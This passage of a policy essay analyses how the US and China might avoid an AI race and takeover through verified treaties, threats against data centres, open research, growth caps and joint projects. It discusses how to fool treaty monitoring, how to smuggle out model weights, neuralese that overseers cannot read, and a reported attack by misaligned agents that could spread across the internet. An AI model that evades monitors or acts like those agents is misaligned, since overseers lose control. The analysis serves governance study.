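| **Signal for a response** | Missile launches or nuclear explosions | Intelligence that a rival is close to dominance | Evidence that a party has broken the agreement |
| **Speed of response** | Minutes if weapons are vulnerable, longer if they can survive an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds, possibly after months of sabotage | Days in 2033 and perhaps hours by 2040 |
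| **Survivability** | Some nuclear weapons must survive | Data centres must stay vulnerable | New data centres must stay vulnerable, while cold storage survives |
| **Cost of a false alarm** | Possibly nuclear war | A damaged project, or a war if the target retaliates | Most of both countries' computing power and, later, much of their economies |

MACD has an advantage over MAIM because inspectors are already inside the data centres and both governments have agreed to the penalty. But the penalty is far larger than the early steps in MAIM, and by 2040 there might be very little time to decide whether to impose it.

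### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Suppose a government values the deal at 60, a successful breakout to superintelligence at 100, and the loss of its data centres at 10. It will keep the deal only if it thinks its rival has more than a 44% chance of stopping a breakout in time. The rival would have to notice the breakout, be able to destroy the data centres, and decide to do so. If the rival had a 90% chance at each of the first two steps but only a 50% chance of deciding to act, its overall chance would be about 41%, too low to deter. With a 60% chance of deciding to act, its overall chance would be about 49%, which is enough to deter.

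Forethought doubts all three steps. A defector might interfere with the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses. It might also disable the chips' shutdown mechanism in advance and fly in troops to protect its data centres. Forethought suggests guardrails to stop AIs everywhere from looking for such weaknesses, and a ban on armed forces near their own country's data centres. A defector could also copy its AI and research to another site before the rival attacked. Plan A's slow outside connections should make that harder, although a government planning to cheat would presumably try to get around them.

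Forethought's greatest concern is whether a country would carry out its threat. Nuclear deterrence stops Russia from attacking the United States because the United States would attack back. By the same logic, China would not destroy American data centres because it would then lose its own. But Plan A needs China to be willing to destroy them if the United States broke the deal. China would have to choose between destroying the data centres, which would bring certain and immediate economic disaster, and joining the race, which would let it keep everything it had built.

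Destroying the data centres would not help China win the race. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the computing power in cold storage and China has 8%. If only cold storage survived, China would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. Companies would also lobby against destroying data centres. Forethought points to Nvidia's successful campaign against American export controls on its chips and expects far greater pressure when most of the economy is at stake.

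Leaders might still act if they believed that a fast intelligence explosion would probably kill them even if they were ahead in the race. Forethought accepts this but thinks the belief may not last through changes of president and public mood, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long.

The arrangement in Plan A avoids some of this difficulty when a country leaves openly. If American staff are leaving Mongolia anyway, both governments would probably rather see the equipment wrecked than fight over it. A secret breakout is harder to deal with, because the defector wants to keep its data centres running for as long as possible.

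Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could remove the hesitation by bombing data centres after detecting a violation, without asking a human. This would make the threat more believable but false alarms much more damaging. With the monitoring described in the last section, 10% of years without a violation produce an alarm. A system that acted on every alarm would have about a 65% chance of mistakenly destroying both countries' data centres within ten years. If it waited for two independent alarms, the chance would fall to about 10%, which is still very high for a mistake on that scale.

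### Red lines

A bid for AI dominance is harder to recognise than a missile launch. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI. In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author asks readers to imagine nuclear deterrence without radar, where the only sign of an attack is a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that one has probably begun. Each government would be less confident that the other would respond to a real attack, and would have more reason to fear retaliation for an attack it had not made.

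This objection applies more strongly to MAIM, whose trigger depends on what a rival intends and how close it is to succeeding. Under a treaty, governments could choose physical triggers, such as expelling inspectors or cutting the power to monitoring equipment. Everybody would know when these happened, and a government with an innocent reason could give notice. But the most dangerous violation would be one hidden from inspectors and cameras that were still in place. Physical triggers would not catch it, so someone would still have to interpret disputed evidence.

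### Striking first

*To MAIM or Not to MAIM* argues that the AI race strengthens the incentive to destroy a competitor's infrastructure first. Under MAIM, a country close to superintelligence would expect sabotage and might attack its rival's cyber forces or missiles before the rival could use them. It might also rush to finish building superintelligence. In nuclear deterrence, submarines reduce this pressure because a country that waits can still retaliate, but data centres have no comparable protection.

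Under Plan A, dry tinder creates the pressure. Forethought warns that a government might break out only because it feared that another was about to. For example, a government that worries about losing control of its AI might value a successful breakout at 50 and the deal at 60. If a rival's breakout would leave it with 0, it would still do better by breaking out first once it thought the chance of the rival breaking out was above about 17%.

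MACD helps here even if it is unreliable. Suppose it stops half of all breakouts, and each country gets a payoff of 10 when it does. Breaking out is then worth only 30 on average, and the government will wait unless it thinks the chance of a rival breakout is above about 55%. An imperfect threat could therefore keep two cautious governments from breaking out, though it might not deter a reckless one.

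A third power would complicate this. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so that neither country alone could destroy all of its computing power. China and Europe could also break out together, and the United States would be unable to stop them.

### Unequal stakes and unrelated quarrels

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China's economy might depend less on AI chips than America's. China could then sign the agreement, wait for both economies to become reliant on AI, and trigger the destruction of the data centres because America would lose more. An American politician who foresaw this would oppose signing.

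The cold-storage shares favour the United States. If everything outside cold storage disappeared, it would have ten times as much computing power as China, up from less than twice as much. An American president who cared mainly about relative power might find that attractive. The shares were presumably meant to prevent either country from gaining relative to its position before the deal, but they do not prevent one from gaining relative to its position in 2040. China, however, would keep what it had learned from years of published research and would probably have caught up in chip manufacturing. Forethought thinks China would be in a much stronger position in a new race than it is today, especially if the data centres survived. It does not consider this a decisive objection, because it expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

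Either government could also use the threat in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines Chinese leaders refusing to sign the deal because an unstable American president might one day trigger the destruction of the data centres for some unrelated reason. A leader might find that destruction easier to order than a nuclear strike, because no missiles would have to hit either country's cities.

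Plan A's main protection against this is that whichever government starts the destruction also loses its own data centres. That should deter a government from carrying out the threat over tariffs, but not necessarily from hinting at it. Withholding the "continue" messages for a day would do less damage and be reversible. It could serve as a warning over a suspected violation, which the plan otherwise has no way to give, but it would also be a tempting way to apply pressure over Taiwan. A rule that pauses both countries' chips at the same time would make such pressure more damaging to the country applying it.

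Friedman argues that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily stabilise a relationship, and complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and not as sovereign states. Each country would host a likely target, so it could demand money, technology or security guarantees, and a new government might want the data centres gone. Mongolia also borders Russia, which could see a large American presence there as a threat.

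### Research that needs few chips

All of these threats depend on dangerous AI needing a large data centre. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* says the plan largely discounts the possibility that a small laboratory will find an approach that needs far less hardware. The participant mostly agrees with the plan, estimating that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, but considers the point crucial. If the estimate is wrong, a government could lose its data centres and still continue the dangerous work on ordinary computers.

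Plan A makes a successful covert project somewhat more likely by publishing research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could use 38% of all progress if nearly all training code and algorithms were public. Governments could cut that to 7% by isolating researchers and auditors for long periods, but outsiders would then learn almost nothing about whether the AI was safe. The paper puts the risk of a covert project overtaking AI development under the deal, or coming close enough to force the parties to act, at about 20%. MACD can do little about this risk because governments cannot threaten data centres they have not found.

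### Building less to destroy

Forethought's alternative is to ban new chips and factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Far less computing power would then build up that could fuel a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and the countries would not need to threaten most of each other's economies. Plan A prefers hardware progress because covert projects could steal software, and because smaller, more efficient AIs might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read, whereas many of today's systems reason in written text. Forethought thinks developers could reduce the risk of theft by favouring algorithms that work only at very large scale, or that run badly on the chips a covert project would have.

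It leaves open which approach is safer, but recommends starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could build more hardware later if they needed it, although this would take time. If they had already built 10,000 times as much hardware and then found that they could not reliably destroy it, they would have to persuade their own citizens to give it up.

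## Trade, open research and shared wealth

Threats against data centres can deter a government that already wants to break an agreement. Trade, open research and shared wealth would give it less reason to want to break the agreement in the first place. In the earlier example of preventive war, a state was tempted to attack because its chance of winning was about to fall from 50% to 10%. If it expected the chance to stay at 50%, fighting later would be worth the same 30% of the stake as fighting now, so it would lose nothing by waiting. A government that expects to get advanced AI soon after its rival also has less reason to cut safety work short.

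For this to work, the country in the lead has to let the other catch up, which gives it a temptation to attack early, though a smaller one. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war would fall from 60% to 50%, with the same costs. Fighting now would be worth 40% of the stake and fighting later 30%, so the leader would gain at most ten percentage points by attacking early, compared with about 30 for the state facing a fall to 10%.

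### Trade in official scenarios

The oldest version of this idea relies on trade. *Global Trends 2040*, a 2021 report by the US National Intelligence Council, describes five possible worlds. "Competitive Coexistence" is the only one whose summary describes the risk of major war as low.

In the National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040*, slow growth in the 2020s frustrates voters in rich countries, and in 2031 the G7 endorses freer trade and investment. China keeps its state-directed economy, but both China and the United States want relief from the trade restrictions of the 2020s and conclude that they need each other to prosper. In the 2030s, they agree to protect their most vital common economic interests. Each leads a rival group of countries, but both step in when a small conflict might grow and threaten the world economy.

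The two countries still compete through influence operations, corporate espionage and cyberattacks, which let them pursue their goals without risking a destructive war. The scenario never mentions AI, although it lists technological dominance among the things they compete for. In an AI race, espionage and cyberattacks would be less safe ways to compete, as the theft of the American model in "AI 2027" suggests.

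The other four worlds are less reassuring. In "A World Adrift", major powers largely ignore international rules, and in "Separate Silos" the world splits into economic blocs. In "Renaissance of Democracies", the United States and its allies pull ahead through faster innovation, which is close to the situation that could tempt a declining rival to attack. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", the European Union and China lead a revival of international institutions after an environmental disaster. A former chair of the council, writing for SMA, a research programme that serves the US military, thinks "Competitive Coexistence" is closest to what he expects. He also thinks an earlier edition of the series relied too much on extending trends from a time when globalisation looked promising.

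The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, now in its seventh edition, looks ahead to 2055 and also has five scenarios, each leading to a different world order. In one, as described in the UK Defence Journal's *UK explores possible future where Russia wins China leads* (2024), Russia wins its war in Ukraine and China comes to lead a new order. If the other great powers accepted Chinese leadership, that world might avoid great-power war too, but trade would not be the main reason. Asia Times, covering the same period, describes a growing race for high-tech leadership but discusses AI mainly as a possible disruption to work, a much smaller change than the arrival of superintelligence.

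Scenarios for 2040 from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2026) assume that the underlying costs of trading will stay low, that competition between the United States and China will continue, and that defence spending will rise. On those assumptions, cheap trade does not stop governments from preparing for war.

### Whether trade prevents wars

Trade did not prevent the First World War, even though Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners in 1914. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until an American embargo in the summer of 1941, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December. European countries were still buying large amounts of Russian gas when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

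These cases show that trade alone is not enough to prevent war, but they don't show that it has no effect, because nobody can list the wars it prevented. France and Germany have not fought since they pooled their coal and steel industries in the early 1950s, but they also had a common enemy in the Soviet Union and American troops close by, so it is hard to say how much trade contributed to the peace.

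The Japanese case suggests that the trade a government expects to have later matters more than the trade it has now. In the example of preventive war, fighting would be worth nothing if it also ended trade worth 30% of the stake, and almost any peaceful offer would be better. But if leaders expected to lose that trade whether or not they fought, they would no longer count it as a loss from war, and fighting would again be worth 30% of the stake. After several years of American export controls, Chinese leaders have good reason not to rely on future supplies of chips.

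Advanced AI could also make trade less valuable. The two countries in Competitive Coexistence cooperate because each needs the other to prosper. A country whose AIs and robots could make nearly everything at home would lose much less by cutting off its rival, although it might still need foreign minerals or chip-making machines. Trade could therefore restrain the great powers early in an AI race but no longer restrain them when the danger was greatest.

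### Making AI research public

Plan A relies more on shared knowledge than on trade. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leading developers, mainly through "total research transparency", a policy of making public nearly all the algorithms, code and experiments behind the most advanced AI.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains how this would work. AI companies would do their research in shared compounds of data centres, which the US and China would monitor. One database in each compound would hold the models' weights and some of the training data, and no human could look inside it. A second would hold almost everything else, including the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone could ask for information from the second database, and whatever left the compound would also go into a free public archive. Outsiders could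 buy computing time inside the compound and run experiments on half-trained models, as the companies' own researchers do.

Open research should weaken the race between companies, because a company that found a better algorithm would immediately share it with its competitors. For example, many researchers think it would be a shame to lose AIs that reason in readable text, but companies may work on neuralese, a form of reasoning that humans can't read, because they expect someone else to do it first. With open research, each company could see that nobody else was seriously trying, and would gain no lasting advantage by trying itself. If only government auditors could see the research, a company could still hope to keep its advantage, and would have a motive to persuade the auditors that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounded.

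Openness should also help governments judge each other's AI capability more accurately. If Chinese and American researchers could test the same models, their governments would be much less likely to disagree about who was ahead. They could still disagree about how useful the models would be in battle, because Plan A opens up AI research but not military planning.

Even if sharing algorithms gave both countries equally good software, the United States would still have more computing power than China and could run almost twice as many AIs in the scenario's 2040. Sharing would make the American lead more visible and perhaps less frightening.

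### Whether openness spreads dangerous knowledge

The danger is that covert projects would read the published research too. The supplement compares three ways of allowing research to continue and roughly estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research compound | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
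| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and researchers who remember what they saw | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors have to stay inside | About 14% |

The authors estimate that redacting the reports would reduce the leak by less than a third, because people can memorise an algorithm and take it home. A government that wanted real secrecy would have to confine its researchers, and the public would have to trust the decisions of the auditors inside. The authors think bad regulation is a greater danger than covert projects, and they expect outside experts to catch many of the mistakes that a few overworked officials would miss. If the estimates are right, this is a good argument against redaction, which gives up much of the public scrutiny for a modest gain in secrecy, but it is less convincing against full confinement. The authors say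 they are not security experts and want experts to make their own forecasts.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the scenario, supports open research provided that governments can suppress covert projects. The reviewer has become more nervous about that condition, because it depends on uncertain guesses about how much computing power a covert project would need. One reply in a discussion of Zvi's post is that sudden breakthroughs using far less computing power than the leading systems seem rare. But openness might make them more common, even though Plan A discourages new algorithms, because many more people could build on the latest results.

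The plan would still keep the weights secret, since anyone who had them could run a finished system without training one. The compound's outgoing connection would carry only about one megabyte per second, and users would bid for access to it. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection could copy two terabytes of weights in about 23 days. The claim that copying would take decades therefore holds only if the models are much larger or the thief can hide only a little data in the traffic.

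In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one commenter expected terrorists to engineer pandemics if governments allowed open-weight models. Kokotajlo, who had offered to drop the ban on such models, agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought that better defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. Publishing training methods is safer than releasing the weights, because a terrorist group would still need many chips to use them. The plan also requires data centres to keep records when people use AI for research relevant to engineered pandemics.

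### Whether companies would give up their secrets

Open research would benefit a company in tenth place, which would publish a few modest discoveries and learn nearly everything the leaders know. A leading company would reveal far more than it learned and lose what the supplement describes as its main protection from competitors. American law treats trade secrets as property, so the leading companies would probably go to court as well as lobby Congress.

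The authors expect these companies to oppose the plan. They expect much of the US executive branch to oppose it too, because governments generally avoid giving a geopolitical rival information it could use against them. The United States would give away more than China as long as American companies had the better algorithms.

Other companies, universities and countries would gain from the policy, so it could have many supporters. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the leading companies' objections will carry less weight once AI becomes a bigger political issue. Those companies could also still make money. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggested that companies with equally capable models would compete on privacy. They could also compete on price and reliability, as cloud providers do today. But this would probably be less profitable than selling something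 nobody else has, and the companies seem unlikely to accept it unless the law forces them to.

Forced openness could also discourage some useful research. A company that tests its AI for bad behaviour might have to publish embarrassing results at once, so it might choose easier tests. The supplement calls this "safety theater" and treats it as an acceptable drawback. It is probably a smaller problem than the companies' opposition, because outsiders could buy computing time and run the harder tests themselves.

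### Limits on growth

Even if both countries had the same algorithms, one might use them to grow faster. In the earlier example, the American economy grows 150% a year and China's grows 100%, so the gap widens by a factor of 1.25 each year and is ninefold after ten years. The American economy would be twice the size of China's after just over three years, so Chinese leaders would not have long to decide whether to act.

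Plan A therefore lets total production of robots and computing power grow at most fourfold a year. In the scenario's 2032, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. Companies trade permits, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. At that price, permits for all 80 million would be worth $16 trillion, roughly half of America's current GDP, so companies would have an enormous incentive to cheat or lobby for a higher cap.

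Even under the cap, American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, which would make the economy about 34 times larger. The reviewer guesses 30–60% a year instead, which would make it 5 to 17 times larger.

A cap limits the faster country without helping the slower one, so it does not guarantee equality. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the limit as one doubling of the economy a year. If the United States grew at that limit and China grew by only 60% a year, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise by a factor of 2/1.6 = 1.25 each year, as in the uncontrolled case. After ten years, the American economy would again be about nine times larger. Open research should make such a large difference less likely, but China would also need enough chips, energy and factories to keep up.

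The reviewer thinks the starting numbers would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. If China and the United States both expand their robot fleets fourfold a year, a country that starts with twice as many robots will keep that two-to-one lead. The reviewer thinks a limit per person would reduce China's lead. The United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country had when it signed, and such limits would also encourage both countries to build as fast as possible during the talks. They would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving the robot cap out of the main agreement for a year or two. This seems sensible, since an early deal on chips would be more useful than a complete deal that came too late.

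All this matters much less if AI has a smaller effect on growth. Researchers at RAND modelled 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents would add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, compared with limiting AI to tools. If one country grew by 6.8% a year and another by 3%, the first would be about 44% larger after ten years, not nine times larger. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to do every human task would lead to explosive growth, but mostly leaves that case out of its analysis. A government that plans around the smaller estimates will see little reason to sign an agreement that gives up its growth.

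A ninefold economic gap also might not let one country crush the other. North Korea's economy is far less than a ninth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons still make attacking it very dangerous. Growth limits matter most if the richer country could turn its wealth into technology that defeated nuclear weapons, or if its rival feared that it could.

### Whether other countries would get their share

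In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and Manning define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They find three common motives for it: inclusive growth, technological self-determination for poorer countries, and geopolitical aims such as stronger partnerships.

The geopolitical motive can work against peace. Both superpowers are already recruiting partners. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supplies needed for AI, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation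 Organization* (2026). Sharing within each group may benefit its members but make the other superpower feel surrounded. Under Plan A, sharing would extend across both groups, so no country would have to choose a side to get advanced AI.

It is doubtful that the superpowers would keep paying. Astral Codex Ten describes the benefits for other countries as a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", because those countries can't do much with AI on their own. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that for any plan to spread power, there is a similar plan in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always do better by choosing the second plan. The essay's author also doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much say, since China would object to the risk of being outvoted.

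Kokotajlo replied that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments sharing it, some of them democratic, would be much better than one dictator. This is a fair defence of Plan A against the alternatives, but it gives Kenya or Peru no way to enforce payment of a promised share. The payments also depend on the agreement surviving. If the agreement had the 48% risk of failing within ten years that Friedman cites from the authors, and payments stopped when it failed, a country promised 1% of AI income in the tenth year should expect only about 0.52%, even if both superpowers meant to pay.

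Some countries could insist on better terms. Rodriguez and Cox report that the agreement would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, for instance, could withhold machines the superpowers need, because the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines is based there. Countries without such leverage would be safer taking benefits that are hard to withdraw. Nobody can take back a published algorithm, and a government has some control over a data centre on its own territory, but a share of income depends on new payments every year.

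## One joint project or one leading power

Treaties, threats and shared research all leave at least two rivals developing advanced AI. Governments could instead try to reduce the number of competitors. They might merge the leading programmes into one project, or one country might get far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken. In the contest entry "Core Central", countries join a single AI system because it helps them govern. A real project would also need a way to stop reluctant countries from building their own.

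### An American project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how the US government could bring American AGI development into a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should.

The AI companies might stay privately owned. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct American industry for national defence, and the government could use it to make companies accept contracts and to control who gets chips. If the project took the computing power that frontier training requires, nobody else in the country could build a rival. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether the government could do this without Congress or the courts. The act doesn't apply in China, so this project would end the race between American companies but not the one between countries.

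Ending the domestic race would still make caution easier. A company that promises to stop at a certain level of danger may break its promise if a less careful competitor carries on, whereas a single project could set one limit for everybody. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. The board would vote before training began, between the main stages of training, before staff used the AI inside the project, and before the AI got more access to data or other systems. Each time, a supermajority would have to accept the technical team's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Any engineer could halt training immediately, but extending the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people.

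She doubts that anyone can write watertight safety cases for very advanced AI in time, so she expects pauses to be necessary. If the project paused for long, the United States would tell China, ideally share verifiable evidence of the danger, and seek a non-proliferation treaty. To make a treaty possible, a separate team would develop verification technology from the start, working outside the secret part of the project so that foreign researchers could help. Similarly, in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor underground nuclear explosions.

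Her plan for China reaching AGI first is much less detailed. She lists it among the crises that a special government office should prepare for, but doesn't say what the office should recommend. This omission is serious because board members who think China is about to win may accept a weak safety case. She suggests separating the officials who estimate Chinese progress from the people who build American AI, since the builders might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress for their project's lack of caution.

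*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal artificial general intelligence if China gets it first. If that is feasible, China could presumably do the same to an American project, and neither country could count on a long monopoly.

### A project that several countries own

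A multinational project could end the race between countries, but only if China joined. CERN is the usual model, but ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, is closer in one respect because its members include the United States, China and Russia. They mostly contribute parts instead of money and share the technology, but they can also run their own fusion programmes. If members of an AGI project could run their own AGI programmes, the race would continue, so they would have to ban national projects and enforce the ban with much the same chip counts and inspections as Plan A.

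The United States proposed something like this for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A joint AI project could fail over the same question of who goes first. The leading country would want working inspections before it handed over its best models, and the others would want access to those models before they closed their own programmes.

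Members would also have to decide what they get for their contributions. If each received a copy of the finished AI, any of them could leave and continue development alone. If the AI stayed in a shared data centre, members would depend on whichever country had troops nearest to it. They could reduce this problem by splitting the hardware between several countries, so that the AI could run only with the consent of most of them, but this would also let a few members shut the project down during an unrelated quarrel.

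### Amodei's proposal and China's answer

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without combining it into a single project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a badly aligned group of agents may do. He worries that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. Under his plan, companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe.

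He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has committed to this already.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, so the second step would need a government waiver. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on self-improving AI, which Amodei bases on the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles but cannot measure how fast an AI improves itself.

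Until China agrees to something, the plan depends on the American lead. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Amodei as wanting "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that democracies have room to slow down. His methods include stricter chip controls, better security, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one AI on the outputs of another.

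China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes a harsher response from the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government has rejected calls to slow down because it sees them this way. Her account is better evidence than Sacks's similar claim.

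This reaction is unsurprising, since the plan asks China to cooperate while the United States tries to increase its lead. The New Indian Express applies a game model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Besides mutual restraint, mutual racing and the stag hunt described earlier, the model has a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses while the other state sprints to catch up. The newspaper thinks Amodei expects this situation. In the model, the sprint ends when the trailing state becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. This favours sharing evidence of danger with Beijing, but the essay spends only one sentence on that and three paragraphs on chips. Chip controls could still help the leader by slowing the sprint.

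The United States hasn't accepted the plan either. President Trump dismissed the warnings and wrote that "whoever wins AI, wins". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The outside evaluators answer part of this objection because they could report a company that broke its promises, but they would not decide how fast the industry should go.

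### How much time a lead would buy

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. A lead can provide that time only if it is long enough and the leader is willing to give up the lead.

Kokotajlo recently asked an audience of about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was a lead of about three months, with a third of it, or one month, given up for safety. A show of hands is a crude measure, but many of these people have inside knowledge of the companies.

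The company in second place will probably be American too. If all the American companies slowed down together, or the government merged them, the relevant lead would be the one over China, which the critic of Plan A quoted earlier put at perhaps eight months. Giving up a third of that lead would provide almost three months, and giving up all of it would provide eight. This is a strong argument for a national project or for Amodei's second step, because either could more than double the available time without improving anyone's AI. But even eight months is less than the year Amodei hopes for.

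A leader that gave up only a third of its lead would need to be three years ahead to gain one year. Greenblatt (2025) considered one plan in which the US government secures a lead of one to three years and another in which the leading company has a lead of only two to nine months, so three years is the longest lead in either plan.

Leads may also shrink quickly during an intelligence explosion. Suppose China is eight months of ordinary research behind the United States. If China's AI makes research ten times faster, as in "AI 2027", China could catch up in about 24 days while the United States paused. The leader would do better to slow down before its rival had such an AI, but the danger would be less obvious then and the pause harder to justify.

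A leader can also use computing power for safety instead of waiting. In one scenario in "AI 2040", American companies claim they can use 20% of their compute for safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the remaining 80% would let them develop AI at 89% of full speed. A year's work would then take 13.4 months, about six weeks longer than at full speed. But some safety work needs time more than computing power, for example when people have to understand a surprising result.

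### Plans B, C and D

The AI Futures Project expects whoever wins the race to have little lead and not to slow down alone. It therefore presents strategies that rely on a lead as worse alternatives to Plan A. Hamamoto (2026) summarises these strategies in *What Is AI 2040?* and reports estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors. In the table, "takeoff" is the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over the world. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely the world is to follow each plan.

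| Plan | What the United States does | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the larger lead on safety | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies and uses measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
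| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland, who is judging his own team's proposal, is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

If the estimates are roughly right, the extra time explains only part of the benefit. Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds about five weeks to the takeoff and 15 percentage points to the chance of avoiding a takeover, while moving from Plan C to Plan B adds one or two years but only 10 points. How the leader uses the delay also seems to matter a great deal. A company that pauses to investigate a dangerous model may reduce the risk more than a government that gains two years through sabotage but spends much of its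 attention on the conflict.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a few months would be enough in practice. It expects the safety teams in Plan C to be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) still defends a version of this plan as a fallback. Safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted, then release their AI just before less careful competitors caught up. They would spend most of the pause studying systems just short of superintelligence, which should teach them more than the same time spent on weaker ones.

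Alexander rejects the view that careful companies must all stop immediately, whatever their competitors do. He argues that if the race continues without them, the companies least concerned about safety will make the final decisions. He accepts that his plan is dangerous. It also requires the careful companies to know almost exactly how far ahead they are, because they could lose the lead by waiting a month too long.

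### How rivals and allies would respond

Plan B combines both ways of reducing the number of competitors in the AI race. The US president merges the staff, computing power and algorithms of the main American companies into one project and invites other countries to support it. Countries that join and follow the rules get access to frontier AI and a share of the benefits, while those that refuse "will become our adversaries".

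Allies and rivals have little reason to trust this offer, because Washington will not admit foreign inspectors and has no satisfactory answer when they ask how to check that the United States is following the rules. Even a country with a lead needs verification if it wants others to hold back, since countries that can't check on its project may look for ways to build their own. In Plan C, Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea press for a deal that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let them run frontier projects. The deal fails because China insists on inspections and Washington refuses them.

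China also has the motive, described earlier, for a preventive attack. In Plan B, the two countries move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031, the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war. The project replies that armed forces would prepare attacks under any plan, including its own. That is true, but Plan B gives them much more reason to carry out those attacks. Limiting sabotage to cyberattacks would be less provocative, and Lifland estimates it would shorten the takeoff by about a year.

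CNAS thinks that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. A government would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than other means. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would have less reason to attack, but an American lead would also be worth less. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He doubts that the United States could assume it would control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

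CNAS recommends managing the rivalry instead of expecting either victory or full cooperation. Four of its nine recommendations concern the competition directly:

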